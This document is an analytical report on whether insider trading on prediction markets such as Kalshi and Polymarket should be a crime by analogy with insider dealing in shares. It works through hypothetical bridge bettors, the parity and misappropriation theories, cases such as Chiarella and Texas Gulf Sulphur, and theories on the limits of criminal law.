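# Insider trading on prediction markets: whether the law on insider dealing in shares can justify making it a crime

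## What an event contract is and who counts as an insider

Prediction markets are venues where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen, such as a rate cut, an election result or the length of the national anthem at a football final. The University of Iowa opened an early one in 1988 with fewer than 200 traders, and its forecast came within 0.2 percentage points of that year's presidential popular vote, according to *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, by the business-law professors Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, have since made prediction markets a mass retail business, and some of their customers bet on events whose outcome they already know.

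In April 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a soldier with using classified knowledge of the raid on the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro to win more than $400,000. A month later they charged a Google engineer over bets on the company's unreleased search rankings. The law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, describe the soldier's case as the first American prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market. The usual argument for such prosecutions is that a company director who buys shares ahead of a secret merger commits a crime, so a soldier who bets ahead of a secret raid should be a criminal too. How well this comparison holds depends on what people trade on prediction markets, which is not shares, and on who counts as an insider.

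### How an event contract pays

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Alder Street bridge, now under repair, reopens to traffic by 30 June, and in May it trades at 60 cents. A buyer of "yes" puts up 60 cents. The counterparty, the person on the other side of the trade, buys "no" and puts up the remaining 40. At the end of June, one of them collects the whole dollar.

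| | Bridge reopens in time | Bridge stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" buyer, who paid 60 cents | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents |
| "No" buyer, who paid 40 cents | loses 40 cents | gains 60 cents |
| Both together | 0 | 0 |

Whatever happens to the bridge, the traders' winnings equal their losses before fees, so as a group they lose slightly once the exchange takes its fees. Selling early does not change this. If the "yes" buyer sells at 80 cents in June, that buyer makes 20 cents and someone else takes over the position. The combined gains and losses of everyone who ever held the "yes" side still cancel out those of the "no" side.

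The price also serves as a forecast. A trader who puts the chance of reopening at *p* expects a "yes" contract to pay 100*p* cents on average, so buying at 60 cents brings an expected profit of 100*p* − 60 cents, which is positive when *p* is above 0.6. The "no" buyer's expected profit is 60 − 100*p* cents, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. Optimists about the bridge therefore buy "yes", pessimists buy "no", and the price moves until the money on the two sides balances. This is why people read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance. *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains this reading with the same figures. Traders' bets set the price of an event contract, whereas a traditional bookmaker sets the odds and adjusts them.

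A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. The price depends on how much money traders stake as well as on what they believe, so a few rich or unusually cautious traders can pull it away from what most people believe. The economist Charles Manski showed formally that equating price with probability requires assumptions that need not hold. Low prices are also known to overstate the probability. Macey and Enriques cite a study by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, in which low-priced contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. Prices became more accurate as the deadline approached.

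For someone who knows that the bridge will reopen, *p* is 1, and a contract bought for 60 cents is certain to pay a dollar. That person has reason to keep buying until the price is close to a dollar. Those purchases make the forecast more accurate, but they also take up to 40 cents a contract from the sellers. Much of the dispute over insiders is about which effect should count for more.

### How it differs from a share

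A share is a claim on a company that gives its owner a stake in future profits and usually a vote. Companies issue shares to raise money for the business. A share has no settlement date, and all shareholders can gain together if the company prospers.

Macey and Enriques base their whole argument on this difference. American listed shares are worth roughly $60 trillion, 58 per cent of households own some, and securities of all kinds supply about three quarters of the financing of non-financial corporations. Share prices help determine which factories get built and which drugs get developed. Prediction markets finance nothing, and on this account their product is the price itself, a running estimate of probability that journalists, campaigns and officials can read for free.

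The contrast is real, but less sharp than that. Most share trades also pass between investors, with no money reaching the company. Someone who buys from an unsuspecting holder the day before a takeover bid makes a gain that the seller misses, much as in the bridge example. Event contracts, meanwhile, can serve as insurance. A café beside the bridge that loses customers while the road is shut could buy "no" to offset some of the loss. The regulator's proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), lists this kind of hedging among the uses of these markets. Macey and Enriques answer that businesses so far do very little of it, because the markets are thin and a contract pays out on a stated event, not on a firm's actual loss.

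A company's directors and managers owe duties to its shareholders, but the Alder Street contract is based on a bridge, so no equivalent group owes duties to the contract's holders. This further difference bears directly on insider trading.

### The venues and their regulator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, options and swaps in the United States, and claims exclusive authority over event contracts on the exchanges it registers. Several states dispute this and call the business unlicensed gambling. Part of the dispute is whether event contracts are swaps, a class of derivative. An exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register as a "designated contract market", keep audit trails, monitor its own trading and enforce rules against abuse.

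Kalshi took this route from the start and won approval in November 2020. Polymarket began as an unregistered cryptocurrency platform, and in January 2022 the CFTC announced a $1.4 million penalty for its failure to register. In July 2025, Polymarket agreed to buy a licensed exchange for $112 million, according to Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026). It now runs its original platform offshore and a second one, Polymarket US, under CFTC regulation.

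Trading on prediction markets has grown very fast. Everything-PR puts October 2026 volume at $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket US. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that the venture firm a16z crypto counted a record $123.6 billion across all prediction markets that month, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. If the counts are comparable, all other venues, including Polymarket's offshore platform, handled about $11 billion. The CFTC put volume on its registered prediction markets at a little over $25 billion for the whole of 2025. Investors valued Kalshi at $40 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026).

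These totals overstate how much money is bet on events. Notional volume, the measure a16z crypto used, counts each contract at the dollar it might pay, so a trade at five cents adds a full dollar, and a contract that changes hands ten times adds ten dollars. About $7 billion of Kalshi's $29.2 billion in June 2026 came from crypto perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on the price of a coin, not event contracts. The research firm Sacra estimates that sport made up roughly 80 per cent of Kalshi's fee-generating volume that month. Politics attracts much less trading. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found $2.7 billion of trading on this year's American elections, against $8.5 billion on those of 2024.

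The money at stake at any one moment is even smaller. Macey and Enriques, using an analysis from July, put the value of all outstanding contracts on the two companies' US platforms at under $500 million, though the autumn's growth may have raised that figure. The value of outstanding contracts is a better guide than volume to how much insiders could take, since they can win only what their counterparties have staked.

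The range of subjects has grown along with the money. Exchanges listed roughly 220 contracts in 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. Traders can take positions on how often a basketball announcer will say the word "ankle". Such contracts make insiders of people who previously had no secrets they could trade on, such as the announcer, the editor of a YouTube channel, or the crew of a reality show taped months before it airs. Kalshi's head of enforcement told ABC News for *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) that the exchange opened more than 200 investigations into suspected insider trading in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. The CFTC is also adding rules. Exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction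 markets* (2026) reports that on 4 December the commission approved a final rule on how it will judge contracts tied to war, terrorism, gaming or unlawful acts.

### Three people who bet on the bridge

Suppose that three people buy "yes" on the Alder Street bridge at 60 cents, and that the bridge reopens on 29 June.

A retired engineer lives across the river. Every morning she counts the lorries and photographs the deck, and from the pace of the work she concludes that the crew will finish with days to spare. Nobody told her anything, and anyone could have watched from the same place. A neighbour who saw the road-marking van arrive by luck, rather than by watching the work, would be in much the same position.

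A clerk at the construction company types up a confidential schedule that gives the reopening date, and that evening he buys an event contract on the date. His employer gave him the schedule to type and does not know that he is betting on it. The employer is the source, the party that entrusted the information to the trader.

The site manager decides when the road opens. She buys 10,000 contracts for $6,000. In the last week of June the work is running late, so she skips the final load test, opens the road a day before the deadline and collects $10,000. She has outcome control, the power to cause or prevent the event that the contract pays out on.

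The three traders look the same to their counterparties, each of whom lost 40 cents a contract to someone with an advantage they could not see. But the engineer produced her information herself, the clerk took his from an employer who trusted him, and the manager changed the event that everyone else was trying to forecast and, in doing so, put an untested bridge into use. Haugh, Holden and Turk, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, make similar distinctions and give a real example of a trader like the engineer. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, a 21-year-old TikTok creator stood outside the stadium, timed the anthem rehearsals with a stopwatch, and reportedly made more than $50,000 by betting on the anthem's length. They would allow that trade but forbid what the clerk and the manager did.

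Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. The site manager has both confidential information and control. An outsider can also have control. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win weather contracts. George Santos, the former congressman, reportedly traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He had the best information about his attendance and the final say over it, but apparently he had no employer's secret to betray.

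In this report, an insider bet is a trade in an event contract by someone who uses important information that the public lacks and that came from a special position. The clerk and the site manager both made insider bets, but the engineer did not, however much she knew. The term leaves open whether the trade was wrong or illegal.

Lawyers call the clerk's schedule material nonpublic information, meaning information that is not public and is important enough to affect a trader's decision. Whether information is important enough depends on the contract. Morrison Foerster gives the hypothetical example of an employee who sees the script of a company's earnings announcement in advance and bets on the number of words in it. The word count would decide the bet without affecting the share price. The definition also doesn't depend on how the trader got the information, so the engineer's tally might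 well meet it, at least until she tells somebody.

American law on shares therefore requires more than possession of such information, and two theories describe what else is needed. Under the classical theory, a company insider who trades its shares on secret information deceives the shareholders to whom the insider owes a duty. Under the misappropriation theory, a trader commits fraud by secretly using entrusted information in breach of a duty to its source. The classical theory hardly applies to the bridge contract, because the bridge has no shareholders and the clerk owes nothing to the people who bought "no". Haugh, Holden and Turk make the same point about event contracts in general. The misappropriation theory may apply, because the clerk could owe a duty to the employer. Neither theory covers the site manager's conduct over the load test, which is the worst thing anyone did.

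All three were paid from other people's stakes at the same rate on the same day. Which of them, if any, should the law treat as criminals, and why?

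## The test an analogy must pass to justify a crime

Comparing the clerk with a company director who trades on a secret merger is an argument by analogy, so it depends on what the two have in common. Both kept a secret and took money from strangers, but a good poker player does the same, so those similarities are not enough to justify punishment. Anyone who wants to punish the clerk for the same reasons as the director has to state those reasons and show that they also apply to a bet on a bridge.

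### The dilemma

Some critics doubt that anyone can do this. In numbered steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Some feature of insider trading in shares makes it wrong.
2. Either that feature is present whenever one trader knows more than another, or it depends on something that only share markets have.
3. If it is present whenever one trader knows more, it condemns all informed betting, which prediction markets exist to reward.
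4. If it depends on something that only share markets have, it does not apply to event contracts.
5. So the analogy either condemns prediction markets themselves or leaves insider bets alone.

If the director's offence was knowing something that the sellers did not, then the retired engineer with her photographs of the bridge deck committed it too. If it was betraying the company's shareholders, then the clerk did not commit it, because a bridge has no shareholders.

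Several authors have stated parts of this argument. The philosopher Licon (2026), in *Prediction Markets Reward Insider Trading. They Should*, recalls Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design prediction markets, remarking over lunch that stock markets punish insider trading and prediction markets reward it. Haugh, Holden and Turk, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describe "a bit of a regulatory paradox", in which some informational advantages corrupt a prediction market and others are the reason for having one. Macey and Enriques come closest to stating the whole dilemma. They argue that a rule requiring equal information threatens to make criminals of nearly everyone who trades shares, and that it suits prediction markets even less. They then examine the arguments that insider trading in shares does economic harm, and conclude that on a prediction market each "loses much, if not all, of its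 strength".

The conclusion follows from the steps, but step 2 is false as it stands because it leaves out features that only some bets have. If the director's trade is wrong because it misuses entrusted information, for instance, that reason could apply to the clerk's bet but not the engineer's.

The critics mostly accept this. Macey and Enriques would keep the existing anti-fraud rule for an employee who trades on an employer's secrets, but would let a meteorologist trade on a better model. Haugh, Holden and Turk ask how the trader got the information. They all object to a general ban on trading by people who know more than others, and the dilemma is a strong argument against such a ban. Licon goes further and objects to punishing people who supply inside knowledge, because supplying it is what the market is for. But a market can reward conduct that the law has good reason to forbid, as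 the used-car market does when a thief sells a stolen car.

Macey and Enriques also make a claim about degree that the numbered version does not show. They accept that insiders impose losses on other traders in both kinds of market, but say that the losses matter less where no company is raising money. A harm that differs in degree between the two markets avoids the dilemma, because it is neither universal nor confined to shares, but it may still be too small to justify sending anybody to prison.

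### Four questions for any analogy

An analogy that avoids the dilemma therefore needs a feature that yields "yes" to each of these questions.

1. Does the feature explain what is wrong with insider trading in shares?
2. Is it present in the insider bet?
3. Does it spare ordinary informed betting, such as the engineer's?
4. Does it warrant punishment, and not only a civil or contractual remedy such as damages or dismissal?

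A feature of someone's conduct may be a good reason to punish them even if it has nothing to do with why insider dealing in shares is wrong, but then the comparison with shares adds nothing to the case for punishment. For example, share law offers few parallels to the site manager who skipped the load test because, as Macey and Enriques observe, an individual trader can almost never disrupt a large public company enough to change its real value. If she belongs in prison, it is for what she did to the bridge and to the people who bet on it.

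A feature that condemns both the engineer and the clerk gives a prosecutor no reason to single out the clerk. It is instead an argument against prediction markets themselves. A firm opponent of the markets could accept that both traders are condemned and call for closing the markets, and the states that regard the business as unlicensed gambling are close to this view.

Three explanations of why insider dealing is wrong dominate the debate: one trader knows more than the other, the trade harms the market, or the trader breaches a duty. Whichever explanation a prosecutor chooses, the hardest question is whether that wrong justifies punishment, and discussions of insider trading often skip it.

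### What punishment requires

A civil court orders the clerk to pay his employer to repair a loss, while a criminal court aims to make him worse off and, by convicting him, tells the public that his conduct reflects badly on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* draws this contrast and lists possible consequences of a conviction, including exclusion from some professions and difficulty getting housing or insurance. Theorists therefore think that making conduct a crime requires more justification than showing that society would be better off without it.

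Many of them hold that the state may criminalise only morally wrong conduct. A conviction conveys that the offender did wrong, so convicting someone who did not amounts to official defamation. The encyclopedia also gives the counter-example of a gun ban that might save many lives but would catch a man who keeps a gun safely on his wall because he likes the look of it. Punishing him may be justified if exempting people like him would lead careless owners to think that they were safe too. Supporters of a blanket ban on betting by company staff could defend it in the same way, even though it would catch employees who bet without using inside knowledge.

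Most theorists also look for a harm. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who wrote on the moral limits of the criminal law, understood harm to others as a wrongful setback to their interests. The clerk's counterparties lost no more on each contract than the engineer's did, so a prosecutor cannot rely on the size of their losses and has to explain what made those losses wrongful.

The philosopher Antony Duff argues that a crime is a wrong that concerns the whole political community, and that the offender has to answer for it in the community's courts. Someone too lazy to help a friend move house acts badly, but the matter is for the two friends to settle. Whether the clerk's bet is also a private matter, between him and a construction company, depends on whether the community has a stake in people keeping this kind of trust. It doesn't depend on the number of victims, since stealing from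 one shop's till is plainly a public wrong. The community's stake is easy to show when a soldier bets using war plans, but harder to show when a clerk bets using a building schedule.

The offence must also require a guilty state of mind. The clerk knew that the schedule was confidential and bet on it deliberately, but a customer who overhears two builders in a café may have no idea that the date is a secret. Serious crimes usually require at least recklessness, which here would mean that the customer saw a risk of misusing a secret and took it without justification. According to the encyclopedia, fining companies for breaches of safety rules without proof of fault may be justified, because the fines do not ruin individual lives and may protect many people. Those reasons do not justify imprisoning someone for a bet without proof of fault.

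The philosopher Douglas Husak, who thinks the United States has far too much criminal law, sets stricter terms. *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, the legal scholar Stuart Green's review of Husak's book *Overcriminalization*, lists seven. A criminal law must target a harm or evil that is more than trivial, the conduct must be wrongful, and the offender must deserve the punishment. People who want the law bear the burden of proof. The state must have a substantial interest at stake, the law must directly advance that interest, and there must be no narrower law that would work as well.

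Husak's example is a law against eating doughnuts. The freedom to eat them is not worth much, and the fact that they are unhealthy is enough to justify a tax or a ban on advertising. It is not enough to justify making it a crime to eat them, because people also have an interest in not being punished, which is far weightier than their interest in doughnuts. The same reasoning applies to trivial bets. Few people would miss the freedom to bet on how often an announcer says "ankle", so an exchange needs only a modest reason to bar the announcer from trading the contract. The government needs a much better reason to prosecute the announcer for trading it.

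Husak also wants evidence that a criminal law will achieve its purpose, and complains that legislatures rarely ask for any. Green adds that a law can pass all seven tests and still do more harm than good. One harm he counts is that people give up useful conduct for fear of prosecution. This harm could be unusually large on prediction markets. A vague offence might deter a trader like the engineer, whose bet would have improved the forecast.

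Proportion is harder to judge, because it depends on how serious the wrong is. In 2011 a federal court sentenced the fund manager Raj Rajaratnam to eleven years for insider trading in shares, then the longest such sentence in American history. Anderson (2014), in *Greed, Envy, and the Criminalization of Insider Trading*, reports that prosecutors had asked for 19 to 24 years and that the median sentence had almost tripled in two decades. He complains that judges, politicians and scholars had still not clearly explained the moral wrong or the economic harm. Without that explanation, it is hard to say whether eleven years is too long, and the same uncertainty would apply to sentences for insider bets if they were based on those for shares.

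Theorists disagree about whether any of these conditions is absolute. Some, including Duff, doubt that a few general principles can define the limits of the criminal law and prefer to weigh all the considerations case by case. Even on that view, supporters of a new crime must address each condition.

### Insider trading as cheating

Green argues in his book *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* that insider trading should be a crime because it is cheating. Arnold's review of the book, also titled *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing*, quotes Green's definition of a cheat as someone who violates "a fair and fairly enforced rule" to gain an advantage over another person in the same cooperative, rule-bound relationship. Cheating does not require deception, since a driver who passes a traffic jam on the soft shoulder cheats in full view of everyone.

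This account offers a way out of the dilemma. Under it, a director and a clerk who break the rules of their markets do wrong, but the engineer, who broke none, does not. The wrong then depends on there being a rule, however. In the first quarter of 2026, the two largest platforms revised their rulebooks to bar employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, according to Macey and Enriques. A bet that broke these rules in April might therefore not have been cheating the previous December.

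The account is also little help in deciding what the rule should be. If insider trading is wrong because a rule forbids it, something else has to justify the rule. Anderson therefore imagines a world in which no law forbids insider trading and asks which trades would still be wrong. He concludes that a trade would be wrong only if the trader had promised or otherwise undertaken not to make it. He argues that contempt for greed cannot justify punishing insiders who made no such commitment, because a liberal state punishes people for harming others, not for bad character.

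Not every breach of a fair rule is a crime, and nobody would imprison the driver on the soft shoulder. Mitchell Berman, in *On the Moral Structure of White Collar Crime*, doubts more generally that offences should always match everyday morality. Lawmakers might define a crime more narrowly than the moral wrong because the wrong is hard to prove, or because a broad offence would deter innocent people. On this view, even if the clerk cheated, it could be right for prosecutors to let his employer and the exchange deal with him.

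### Fair notice when courts build the offence

People are entitled to know in advance what they may be punished for. American law on insider trading has always been weak on this point. No statute specifically prohibits it (Green and Kugler, 2011, *When Is it Wrong to Trade Stocks*). Courts built the offence from Rule 10b-5, which the securities regulator issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and from that Act's general ban on "manipulative or deceptive devices", which has never mentioned insiders. In 1968 a federal appeals court took the ban to rest on investors' expectation of relatively equal access to information. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1980, and in 1997 it endorsed the misappropriation theory.

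In 1984, witnesses asked Congress to define insider trading. Anderson reports that the committee in charge thought the case law was already clear enough, though some scholars saw a threat to civil liberties.

The CFTC modelled its 2011 anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, on Rule 10b-5, so the uncertainty carried over to event contracts. The lawyers Kamaraju, Abramowicz and Pohlman (2026) write in *Prediction Markets Are the New Frontier of Insider Trading Enforcement* that the reach of insider trading law "is not fixed by anything Congress wrote" and grows as prosecutors and courts apply fraud statutes to new markets. Prosecutors in the recent cases have relied on the misuse of confidential information and have avoided arguing over whether the thing traded is a security or a commodity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in New Markets* (2026). A defence lawyer quoted in Bloomberg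 Government's *Prediction Market Policing Will Test Insider Trading Law Limits* says it is unclear how courts will treat such charges when the information belongs to the government. In February 2026, weeks after the Maduro raid, the CFTC issued an advisory about two traders whom an exchange had disciplined, but it said only that they had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1.

Prosecutors can fairly reply that people also get warning from ordinary morality. A soldier with a top-secret clearance does not need a statute on event contracts to know that he may not profit from war plans. But that warning is much weaker in other cases. Green and Kugler describe a survey by Meir Statman in which only 5 per cent of American finance professionals found it acceptable for a lawyer to trade on a client's secret takeover plan, but 72 per cent found it acceptable to trade after overhearing executives discuss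 good sales figures. If most professionals find a trade acceptable, an amateur can hardly be expected to infer from a ban on fraud that the trade is a crime.

A legislature can rely on the analogy with shares as a reason to write a new offence, which applies to later bets. A court that relies on the analogy to stretch an old offence punishes someone for a bet already made, so it needs to show that the offence's existing wording covered that bet.

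### A control case: the burglar

An easy case is a useful check on the four questions. Macey and Enriques mention a trader who breaks into a law partner's filing cabinet, to show that a rule of equal access would treat a burglar and a diligent researcher alike. Suppose a man with no connection to the Alder Street bridge breaks into the construction company's office at night, reads the confidential schedule and buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at 60 cents.

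The relevant feature is that the burglar stole the information. If he had stolen a secret merger plan from the office and bought shares, the theft would also explain what was wrong with that trade. Theft less obviously explains the ordinary case of a director, who does not break in anywhere, although Macey and Enriques regard unauthorised insider trading as a kind of theft from the company. The burglar's bet certainly involves theft, and a rule against using stolen information would not cover the engineer, who stole nothing. The theft also warrants punishment, because burglary is a serious public wrong, the man knew what he was doing, and written laws gave him ample notice.

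At least one feature therefore escapes the dilemma, so the dilemma cannot show that every insider bet is innocent. But the burglar would deserve a conviction even if he had read the schedule and never placed a bet, so neither the bet nor the comparison with shares helps to justify convicting him.

One reason to make the bet a crime in addition to the burglary is that a betting market lets a burglar profit from what he has read, much as a dealer in stolen goods lets a shoplifter profit from what he has taken. Punishing the bet might make such break-ins less attractive, but Husak would ask whether a sentence for burglary and the loss of the winnings would deter them just as well. The clerk is a harder case because he committed no crime before he placed his bet. Typing the schedule was his job, so if he deserves punishment, it must be for using what he read.

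## Unequal information as the wrong

Most people who object to the clerk's bet would probably call it unfair, because he knew when the bridge would reopen and the people who sold to him did not. American judges once gave much the same reason for the law on insider trading in shares, and European law is still based on it. If unequal information is the wrong, the clerk is easy to compare to the company director, since both knew more than the people they traded with.

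### The case for equal access

In November 1942 the Transamerica Corporation, which controlled the tobacco company Axton-Fisher, wrote to the other shareholders offering $40 for each Class A share and $12 for each Class B share. Transamerica knew that the tobacco in the company's warehouses had risen steeply in value, and the other shareholders did not. Shareholders who had accepted the offer sued in the District of Delaware, claiming that a Class A share had been worth more than $200 (*Speed v. Transamerica Corp*, 1951). The judge, quoted by Macey and Enriques, explained that the rule against such purchases provides "some degree of equalization of bargaining position". Because Transamerica controlled the company, however, he did not have to decide what buyers and sellers who are strangers owe each other.

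The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the idea much more broadly in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968). In November 1963 the company drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and brought up a core so rich in copper and zinc that none of the company's expert witnesses had heard of a comparable first hole. The company hid the hole, drilled a barren one elsewhere and began to buy the surrounding land. Over the next few months, insiders and people they had allegedly tipped off increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and bought options on 12,300 more. The shares cost about $17 when drilling began. They closed above $36 the day the company announced the discovery the following April, and reached $58 a month later.

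The court held that investors on an impersonal exchange may justifiably expect "relatively equal access to material information", and that Congress wanted them all to face "identical market risks". It accepted that some investors would do better than others, since those risks include trading against somebody richer or cleverer, and an insider need not share an educated guess with the public. The court objected to the insiders trading at little risk to themselves. They would make a fortune if the ore turned out to be plentiful and lose little if it did not, because the public would never learn that there had been reason to hope and the price would hardly fall.

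The fairness argument is strongest in this form because it leaves people free to profit from skill. People who bet accept that they may lose to a better forecaster, but they don't agree to bet against someone who has seen the result. By this standard, the clerk's bet looks worse than the geologists' purchases, because the schedule left very little doubt about the bridge, while one rich drill core leaves some doubt about whether there is a mine.

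The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, welcomed the decision as "a long step forward", and the ruling remained the leading authority on insider trading for a decade, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*. But Bainbridge (2018), in *Equal Access to Information*, argues that the court misrepresented the precedents and articles it cited for equal access. If so, the judges presented a new principle as an old one, though it might still be a good principle.

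### The printer who worked out the names

Vincent Chiarella marked up copy for Pandick Press, a New York firm that printed takeover announcements. Bidders left company names blank or used false ones until the last night. Chiarella worked out the targets from other details, bought their shares and sold them once the bids became public, making slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. He agreed with the SEC to return the money to the sellers, and his employer dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors then charged him with fraud. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, with all but one month suspended.

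In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a parity rule, which forbids trading on material nonpublic information whether or not the trader broke a duty. The trial judge had applied such a rule by telling the jurors to ask whether Chiarella used material nonpublic information when he knew that other traders had no access to it. The Court reversed his conviction.

Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion rejected the case against the printer for two reasons. First, the statute bans fraud, and not every unfair deal is a fraud. Second, silence is fraud only if the silent party had a duty to speak, which arises from a relationship of trust. Chiarella was not the sellers' agent or adviser, and they had dealt with him only through an anonymous market. To uphold the conviction, the Court would have had to recognise that every trader owes a duty to every other, and it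 would not do so without explicit evidence that Congress wanted such a duty.

The evidence suggested that Congress had not meant to ban all trading on unequal information. Congress allowed a bidder to buy up to 5 per cent of a target company before revealing its plans. It also let specialists, the dealers who matched orders on an exchange, trade for themselves even though they could see customers' pending orders, because they helped keep the market orderly. Powell added that a vague ban on exploiting better access would raise doubts about whether people had fair notice of what was illegal.

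The decision interpreted a statute passed in 1934. Justice John Paul Stevens, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court had not necessarily approved of what Chiarella did. The Court also left open whether Chiarella had defrauded the bidders, a theory of fraud it accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* in 1997. *Chiarella* therefore prevents an American prosecutor from treating trading on unequal information as fraud in itself, but does not prevent a legislature from making it an offence.

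### Where the principle survived

Less than six months after the decision, the SEC adopted Rule 14e-3 for tender offers, in which a bidder invites a company's shareholders to sell their shares to it directly. Once the bidder has taken substantial steps towards an offer, nobody else may trade on secret information about the offer that they know, or have reason to know, came from the bidder, the target or people working for them. The SEC does not have to prove a breach of duty. Four of the five deals that Chiarella traded on were tender offers, so the rule would have covered most of what he did.

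The European Union went much further. Its Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 bans trading on inside information about a financial instrument by anyone who knows or ought to know that it is inside information, even if they have no connection with the company. The preamble describes the essence of insider dealing as an unfair advantage gained at the expense of people who lack the information. A separate directive requires most member states to make serious, intentional cases a crime.

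Suppose a customer in a café overhears two executives discussing their company's secret merger, understands what he has heard and buys the company's shares. He may well be committing an offence under European law. Unless the deal was a tender offer, he would probably not be guilty in the United States, because he owed no duty to the company or the sellers.

American commodities law, which governs event contracts if the CFTC is right about its authority, has never required traders to have equal information. A grain company uses futures to protect itself against risks that it often understands better than anyone else. *Any Bets on Who Will Regulate Prediction Markets?* (Jacobs, McKay and Salley, 2026) cites a 2009 joint report in which the SEC and the CFTC explained that futures markets had historically let such firms use their nonpublic information. The firm's staff have a duty to trade on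 the best information available. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011, it stated that the rule would not require parity of information.

Macey and Enriques conclude that anyone who wants a parity rule for prediction markets must explain why a theory that securities law abandoned should be revived in a field that never adopted it. "Abandoned" is too strong, since the theory governs takeovers in the United States and share trading across Europe. But the United States and Europe define insider trading in shares differently, and the difference would decide many of the disputed cases on prediction markets. This weakens the argument that insider trading on those markets should be a crime because it is one in shares.

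### The man with the stopwatch

The TikTok creator who bet on the Super Bowl anthem flew from Cincinnati to San Francisco to time the rehearsals, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. His timings were important to the contract, the public did not have them, and he traded on them. A strict parity rule would prohibit his trades, along with those of the retired engineer at the bridge and a campaign donor who pays for a private poll. He could have complied by publishing the timings before he bet, but the price would then have moved before he could buy, leaving him no reason to make the trip.

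A betting market that fully satisfied a rule of equal information would resemble a state lottery. The finance professor Hersh Shefrin, in *Sports Betting and Prediction Markets Will Produce a Lot of Losers*, observes that lotteries typically give everyone equal information and are in that respect fairer than prediction markets. Lottery players have equal information because none of them knows anything about the winning number, which is also why ticket prices can't be used to forecast it.

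European regulators do not apply the principle strictly. British guidance on market abuse gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and phones his broker to sell shares in the factory's owner. He may do so, because he learned of the fire legitimately by observing a public event. The anthem bettor did much the same thing with more planning. A parity rule with this exception would not cover him or the engineer, so its supporters need a principle that distinguishes the passenger from the geologist at Timmins.

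### An advantage that no honest effort could match

In 1979 Victor Brudney, a professor of corporate law at Harvard, proposed a test under which an informational advantage is unfair if other people cannot lawfully overcome it, however hard they work. Justice Harry Blackmun took a similar view in his dissent in *Chiarella*, where he distinguished equal information from equal access. Equal access leaves people free to profit from diligence and judgement, and Blackmun thought that it even protects those profits. Without that protection, the clerk in the bridge example can get to the market first and buy until the price reaches 98 cents, and the engineer then earns almost nothing from her mornings of counting lorries.

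The refined test seems to avoid the dilemma. Under it, the engineer and the anthem bettor did no wrong, but the soldier did, because no lawful effort by an outsider would have revealed the plan to seize Maduro. Only some bets rely on information that outsiders could not lawfully obtain, and the use of such information is not confined to share trading.

But the test gives odd results. Suppose a sound technician inside the stadium had bet on the anthem using the same rehearsal timings. Anyone with a stopwatch could have taken them from the pavement, so honest effort could match his advantage and he would be innocent under the test. If the stadium had been soundproof, he would be guilty. Yet a technician who exploits his employer's rehearsals is equally guilty whether or not people outside can hear them.

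The test also fits poorly with the law on shares, where it should work best. A bidder knows its own plans, which shareholders cannot discover by lawful research, yet Congress lets it buy 5 per cent of the company without disclosing them. Texas Gulf Sulphur bought land around Timmins from owners who had no way of knowing about the ore. The Second Circuit called those purchases a legitimate corporate objective in the same opinion in which it condemned the geologists for buying shares. The landowners were at least as badly placed as the shareholders, so unequal access cannot be the whole difference between the two cases. It also matters that the company, unlike its employees, was entitled to exploit the discovery.

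Contract lawyers had already tried to explain why a buyer may sometimes stay silent. Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that courts tend to protect silence about information that someone deliberately spent money to acquire, such as the results of a geological survey, since nobody would pay for surveys if they had to share the results with the seller. A duty to disclose information learned by chance does less damage, because people will keep coming across it anyway. Saul Levmore, who applied contract law to insider trading in 1982, noticed that a landowner could defeat a right to silence by asking whether the buyer had found ore, so the law might have to tolerate some lies as well.

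Kronman's distinction gives some support for treating the clerk differently from the engineer. The clerk got the schedule without effort or expense, and the company would have produced it whether or not he could bet on it. But the same is true of how the neighbour got her information when she happened to see the road-marking van, and few people would want to prosecute her. In any case, the usual remedy in contract law is to let the seller undo the sale or recover money. Chiarella had agreed to give the money back before prosecutors charged him with a crime.

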